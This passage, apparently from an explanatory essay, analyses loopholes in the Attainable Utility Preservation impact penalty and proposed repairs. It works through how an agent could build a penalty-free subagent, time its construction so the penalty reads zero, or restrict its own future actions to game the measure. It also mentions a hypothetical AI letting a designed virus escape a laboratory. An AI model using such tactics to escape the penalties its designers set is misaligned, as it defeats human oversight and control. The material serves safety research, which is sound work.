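In Armstrong's example, A sends a boulder instead of SA rolling past the red button. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to go south, because its momentum determines where it goes. But SA's program, which A has hardwired, determines where SA goes just as firmly. In the proof, the pair's excess power is a maximum over the policies open to SA. If physics leaves the boulder only one policy, the maximum over its policies adds nothing to A's own power. If SA's program counts as fixed in the same way, SA adds nothing either,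 and the remedy has no effect. To get the 0.470 that the designer wants, one must assume that SA could have departed from its program but that the boulder could not have departed from its course, and the formula gives no reason to treat them differently. Armstrong suspects that no workable definition of a subagent exists, but this example does not prove it.

In a comment on the illustrated summary, Koen Holtman, a computing scientist working on AI safety, attributed the loophole mainly to AUP's subtraction of Q_R(s, ∅), the attainable utility after a no-op. Suppose a visitor is 3 steps from the red button and intends to press it. A can collect R by waiting, so its attainable utility is 0.729 whether or not it has just acted, and the subtraction removes the visitor's effect from the penalty. It removes the effect of a running SA in the same way. Without the subtraction, A would be penalized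 for the visitor as well as for SA, and Holtman concluded that A would then have an incentive to stop people from becoming too good at achieving R. On this view, the loophole exists because the penalty does not distinguish humans from subagents.

Turner replied that, if A can observe the whole world, the change would stop people from optimising R but not from becoming good at it. With partial observation, he thought the change seemed a decent idea. The incentive is narrower, but the visitor is still kept from pressing the button, and inaction baselines exist to prevent that sort of interference.

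Holtman also asked who is responsible when Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase. The answer depends on Carl's age, among many other things, and Holtman expected that penalties for complex environments would have to encode such specifics. Turner disagreed, called responsibility a red herring in impact measurement, and said there was already evidence of simple measures scaling to complex environments. Holtman seems to have the stronger argument on subagents, because good performance in complex environments doesn't show a designer how to penalize A for SA and not for the visitor. The initial inaction baseline doesn't separate the two cases either. It penalizes A for every difference that follows from A's having acted, which covers SA but also includes whatever people freely choose to do in response. Turner had wanted to leave those choices out when he proposed comparing one step at a time.

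## Can the penalty be repaired, and is the subagent even necessary?

In February 2020, Turner proposed his own fix, which keeps the stepwise baseline but replaces the penalty's auxiliary rewards with the agent's task reward, R0.

Turner had already described a trick much like Armstrong's, in which a machine holds A to its original level whenever A starts to optimise the auxiliary reward. His fix relies on the reason an agent wants power, which is to get more of its own reward. If the penalty covers A's ability to get its own reward, R0, a machine that holds that ability down also limits how much R0 A can get, so Turner asked why A would build it.

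A maximises R0 minus the penalty, rather than R0 itself. Turner argued that A's ability to get this penalised reward still cannot rise sharply unnoticed, because subtracting a penalty can only lower the total. A's attainable utility for R0 is therefore an upper limit on what it can get after penalties.

The limit is less useful than it looks because attainable utility counts everything A could do from its present state, including building a powerful SA. For a capable agent, the limit is therefore high from the start. Armstrong made a similar point about AUP in general, that an AI begins with huge potential power and the penalty is supposed to stop it from turning that potential into actual power. Whether AUP works then depends on whether the penalty applies when the AI makes that conversion.

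### The redesigned formula

Write V0(s) for A's attainable utility for R0 in state s, and Q0(s, a) for the matching action value. After some further changes, Turner's penalty for an action a that leads to state s_a, when a no-op would have led to s_∅, is

λ · max(V0(s_a) − V0(s_∅), 0) / (V0(s) − Q0(s, ∅))

In a random world, the terms in the numerator are expected values. The numerator leaves out A's immediate reward, so A can earn any amount now without penalty, provided this doesn't increase its ability to earn more later. It also leaves out decreases in A's ability to get R0, because many mild policies cause them and Turner saw no reason to discourage those policies. The divisor is what A would lose by idling for one turn. Turner introduced it because a superintelligent agent may be so capable that even locking it in a box barely changes its attainable utility, so a penalty on the raw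 change would be tiny. If the divisor is zero, doing nothing is already optimal, and Turner's rule is that the agent should do nothing.

Turner reported one check, in the off-switch gridworld. The earlier version of AUP without rollouts disabled the switch whenever λ was 1 or less, while the new version did so only when λ was 0.125 or less. This is an improvement, but the gridworld contains nothing from which A could build a second agent, so the check did not test subagents. He left open whether the formula would produce mild behaviour in richer environments.

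### Armstrong's two answers

Turner's question depends on the assumption that whatever restrains A also reduces the amount of R0 collected. Armstrong replied that A does not need to keep its own ability to get R0, because SA can cripple A and then maximise R0 itself. Once crippled, A does nothing, and its no-ops incur no penalty under the new formula either.

The remaining penalty is for building SA, and Armstrong proposed a schedule to avoid it. (Turner credits the underlying issue to a forum user called Ofer.) Suppose, as in the teleporter world, that building SA takes 10 turns and SA then needs 3 more to reach the blue button. A programs SA from the start to follow this schedule: if A finishes building in 10 turns, SA restrains A for one turn before setting off, and if A finishes in 11, SA sets off at once. Either way, SA presses the button on turn 14. At every stage, A can expect the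 same amount of R0 whether it builds or pauses, so the numerator is zero. The schedule delays A's plan by one turn, which lowers its value from 0.9¹³ = 0.254 to 0.9¹⁴ = 0.229.

Turner's rule about the zero divisor changes this result, though the following calculation is not part of the published exchange. Once A has spent a turn on the program, the button press is 13 turns away. Building and pausing both leave it 12 turns away, so pausing is optimal, the divisor is zero and A must pause under the rule. But SA's program allows for only one pause, so on the next turn building brings the press to 11 turns away and pausing leaves it at 12. The numerator is 0.314 − 0.282, the divisor is 0.282 − 0.9 × 0.282, and the penalty is 1.11λ. A incurs it on each of the nine remaining building turns, for a discounted total of about 5.5λ, so SA is worth building only if λ is below about 0.04. If the program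 allows for more pauses, A has to take them all first.

However, the rule fails if A can build SA in a single action, as Armstrong assumed in his general construction. Suppose A could build a fast SA that would press the button on turn 13, or a slow one that would idle for a turn and press it on turn 14. Doing nothing now and building the fast SA next turn also leads to a press on turn 14. Building the slow SA is therefore worth as much as a no-op, so the numerator is zero. Because the fast SA was available, the divisor is 0.254 − 0.229 = 0.025. Since the divisor is not zero, the rule does not apply, and A builds the slow SA without penalty.

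So Turner's redesign heavily penalizes building a subagent over many steps, but doesn't penalize building one in a single step. That may offer real protection when a robot has to assemble another robot, but hardly any when a software agent can start a second program with one command.

### What is left without auxiliary rewards

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, thought the redesign had removed the best part of AUP. Auxiliary rewards can measure A's power because A is not pursuing them. Subagents can game this measure, but Shah thought it failed only in very odd circumstances or under deliberate pressure. With R0 alone, the instruction becomes something like "optimise R0, but not long-term R0". Shah thought this resembled satisficing or quantilization, which are both simpler. A satisficing agent settles for a good enough result, and a quantilizing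 agent picks at random from the better options.

His algebra supports him. In a deterministic world where R0 depends only on the state and some action is always better than idling, the divisor equals γ times the numerator whenever A takes the best action. The penalty is then λ/γ, or 1.11λ, the same figure as in the building schedule, and A incurs it at every step of any optimal policy. Shah added up the penalties without discounting them and concluded that the total is infinite. With discounting, the total is 11.1λ, but it still does not depend on how much power the policy gains.

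Replacing the divisor with a constant does not help much. Shah showed that, in a world that changes only when A acts, the penalty at each step is then effectively proportional to V0 of A's current state, so it penalizes A more for reaching better states.

Turner defended the underlying idea with the example of a factory manager whose boss wants a lot of paperclips this month but will fire him if he increases production capacity or upgrades the machines. Shah asked whether the manager may repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours, or switch to a steel that causes fewer defects. Turner said these were good questions but still felt there was a natural concept behind the example.

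Krakovna objected that the redesign sets the task reward and the penalty directly against each other, so the agent will probably either do nothing or maximise R0, depending on λ, and that the redesign cannot prevent side effects even in principle. Turner agreed that his equations worked less well than he had hoped. But he had set out to address power-seeking, which he thought might be the main way a superintelligent agent affects the world, rather than smaller side effects such as broken vases. Krakovna replied with an example of a catastrophe that involves no power-seeking. An AI designs new viruses in a laboratory and lets one escape, which causes a pandemic. The penalty does not apply to the pandemic, because it does not help the AI design viruses, but it does apply to reading a biology textbook, which helps.

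Krakovna and Turner both wanted more experiments. Krakovna proposed testing an agent that can put a strawberry on a plate, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing, to see whether any λ makes it choose the first option. Turner suggested coding Armstrong's gridworld as a project for a newcomer to the field, and Krakovna believed that Armstrong was already working on it. No results from either test appear to have been published, so the subagent argument still rests on worked examples and proofs.

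### A random baseline, and two forecasts

Another proposal in the comments was to base A's penalty on the difference between its action and a random action, instead of the no-op. A could then no longer bring the penalty to zero by idling. A would only need to calculate the expected result over all possible actions, without drawing one at random.

The proposer gave up the random baseline after seeing that A can prepare for it. Suppose A has 100 possible actions and arranges for SA to pursue R0 after 99 of them. If SA's work is worth 0.254 and the remaining action yields nothing, the random baseline is worth 0.251, so A is penalized for a difference of only 0.003. Turner had thought a random baseline would be fine unless it systematically helped the agent get its reward, but an agent that can build SA can make the baseline do that.

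Turner and Armstrong made opposite forecasts based on this history. Turner said that critics had repeatedly announced problems that would doom AUP, and that each had turned out to be a design choice he could change. He cited Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after n successes in a row, the next attempt has a (n + 1)/(n + 2) probability of succeeding, and said he would be surprised if subagents were the insurmountable problem. A commenter took the same record to mean that another problem would follow every patch. Armstrong said that after long experience building and breaking impact measures, he felt they all fail for the same reason, which he could not articulate. He had expected subagents to defeat AUP before he could show how, but was surprised that the restriction on losing power survived.

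Laplace's rule treats the problems as interchangeable, but they aren't. Turner's revisions changed the reward, the scaling and the treatment of losses, but every revision left the no-op unpenalized. He acknowledged that the problem had persisted and that this was some evidence of its difficulty, but he thought the evidence was weak. It seems stronger, because the one attempt to replace the no-op also failed.

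### Self-restriction without a subagent

Armstrong eventually gave Turner a more general diagnosis, which was that AUP fails if an agent can place arbitrary restrictions on its own future actions, because attainable utility depends on what the agent could do and the restrictions change that. SA is just an especially clear way of imposing them. Armstrong also gave the example of Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast before his ship passed the Sirens. Turner basically agreed. Naiff and Goel also treat the subagent as one case of a wider problem, and point out that A could persuade a human to act for it instead.

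In July 2020 Armstrong published an example with no second agent. A starts 8 squares from a blue button, which gives a reward of r = 2 the first time A steps on it. The auxiliary reward gives p = 1 for a red button, which is three squares south of the midpoint of A's straight path to the blue button. A is therefore 7 moves from the red button when it is at either end of the path and 3 moves away when it is at the midpoint.

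On the direct route, the blue button is worth 2 × 0.9⁸ = 0.861. A's attainable utility for the red button rises from 0.478 to 0.729 and then falls back, so the penalties add up to 0.501, leaving A with 0.360. A detour of 46 moves leaves A with −0.856.

Now let A, as a free action, make itself unable to move south for n = 40 turns. Its best plan for the red button would then be to wait above it until the block ends and take three steps south, which is worth 0.9⁴³ = 0.011. A is penalized 0.468 once for this loss, then walks straight to the blue button without affecting the red button's value again. It ends up with 0.393, more than on the direct route. A gives up an option it would never have used, because the penalty counts that option.

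With a 40-turn block, this ordering holds only for γ below about 0.91, and above that the direct route is better. But A needs a block of only 12 turns to cover the walk, by a calculation that Armstrong does not give. The penalty is then 0.9⁷ − 0.9¹⁵ = 0.272, A keeps 0.589, and restricting itself beats the direct route for every γ below 1. Armstrong's totals also do not discount the later penalties. Discounting them raises the direct route's total to 0.505, which is better than the 40-turn block but still worse than the 12-turn one.

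Armstrong calls this behaviour time-inconsistent, meaning that the agent's preferences differ from those of its future self. It also occurs when the baseline is the starting state or initial inaction, since A would still gain by ensuring that it could never reach the red button in under seven turns. A fixed baseline therefore removes the penalty-free no-op, but not A's incentive to restrict its own future actions.

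Shah restated the problem without any conflict between present and future selves. A reward that depends only on the current state and action normally produces a time-consistent agent. A seems inconsistent here because the example treats the block on moving south as outside the environment. If the block is part of the environment, the state must include a variable for whether A can move south, and the penalty makes A's reward depend on that variable. On this account, A is an ordinary maximiser that gets more reward for being restricted, which its designer did not intend. The restatement shows where a repair would have to act but does not supply one, because AUP has to take account of what A can do in order to measure its power.

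### Does a trained agent look for the loophole?

All these arguments assume an agent that maximises its penalised reward. Turner later added a warning to his own proposal that it is a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying goals. In training, reward strengthens or weakens whatever computations produced the behaviour. The resulting system need not have reward as its goal, so it need not search for ways around a penalty.

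By contrast, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a trained reinforcement learning agent keeps trying to maximise the rewards it learned to anticipate, even if they never arrive after deployment, and that a capable one can find new ways to do so by reasoning about consequences. Turner's earlier results do not limit the subagent worry to perfect optimisers either, because his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extended his theorems on power-seeking from optimal agents to a wide range of decision-making procedures.

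Turner's warning weakens the step from "the penalty permits SA" to "a trained system will build SA", but it does not apply to an agent that plans explicitly with the formula. It also gives the designer little reassurance about training, because a system that happens to build a subagent during training and then idles receives no penalty that would discourage it from doing so again.

### Later work on agents that create agents

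Later research on corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown, has had to deal with agents that create other agents. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026) uses a form of AUP with the stepwise inaction baseline. The agent has four safety objectives, which are waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, and keeping the AUP penalty low. Each is weighted to outrank the fifth objective, doing the task. The penalty compares the expected values of a set of auxiliary quantities after the agent's action with their values after inaction. It scores the next state directly, whereas Turner's version measures what the agent could attain from that state, so Nayebi's penalty is closer to twenty billion questions.

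Nayebi's proof covers agents that can spawn others, but it defines the spawning action so that every new agent inherits its parent's values. That action cannot produce Armstrong's SA, which A programs as it likes. If A tried to build SA from ordinary actions instead, it would need human approval for them. The protection would then come from the human noticing what those actions were for, not from the penalty.

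Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility, and proposes checking a fixed number of steps as a feasible alternative. An SA programmed to wait would pass this check if it waited long enough.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) directly penalizes creating agents that will not reliably accept correction, or whose own creations will not. It assumes that the set of actions that create such agents is known, and for taking any of them it subtracts a fixed amount larger than the whole range of the agent's action values, so no benefit from the new agent can make up for it. Because the penalty is not a difference from a baseline, SA cannot cancel it by helping or hindering A. But the designer must know which actions belong in the set, and the paper leaves a comprehensive definition out of its scope. As a short-term approximation,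 it suggests including any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That would not cover Armstrong's A attaching legs to a robot it had programmed by hand. The penalty also doesn't depend on the new agent's power, so A could still build an SA that accepts every correction and is far stronger than A.
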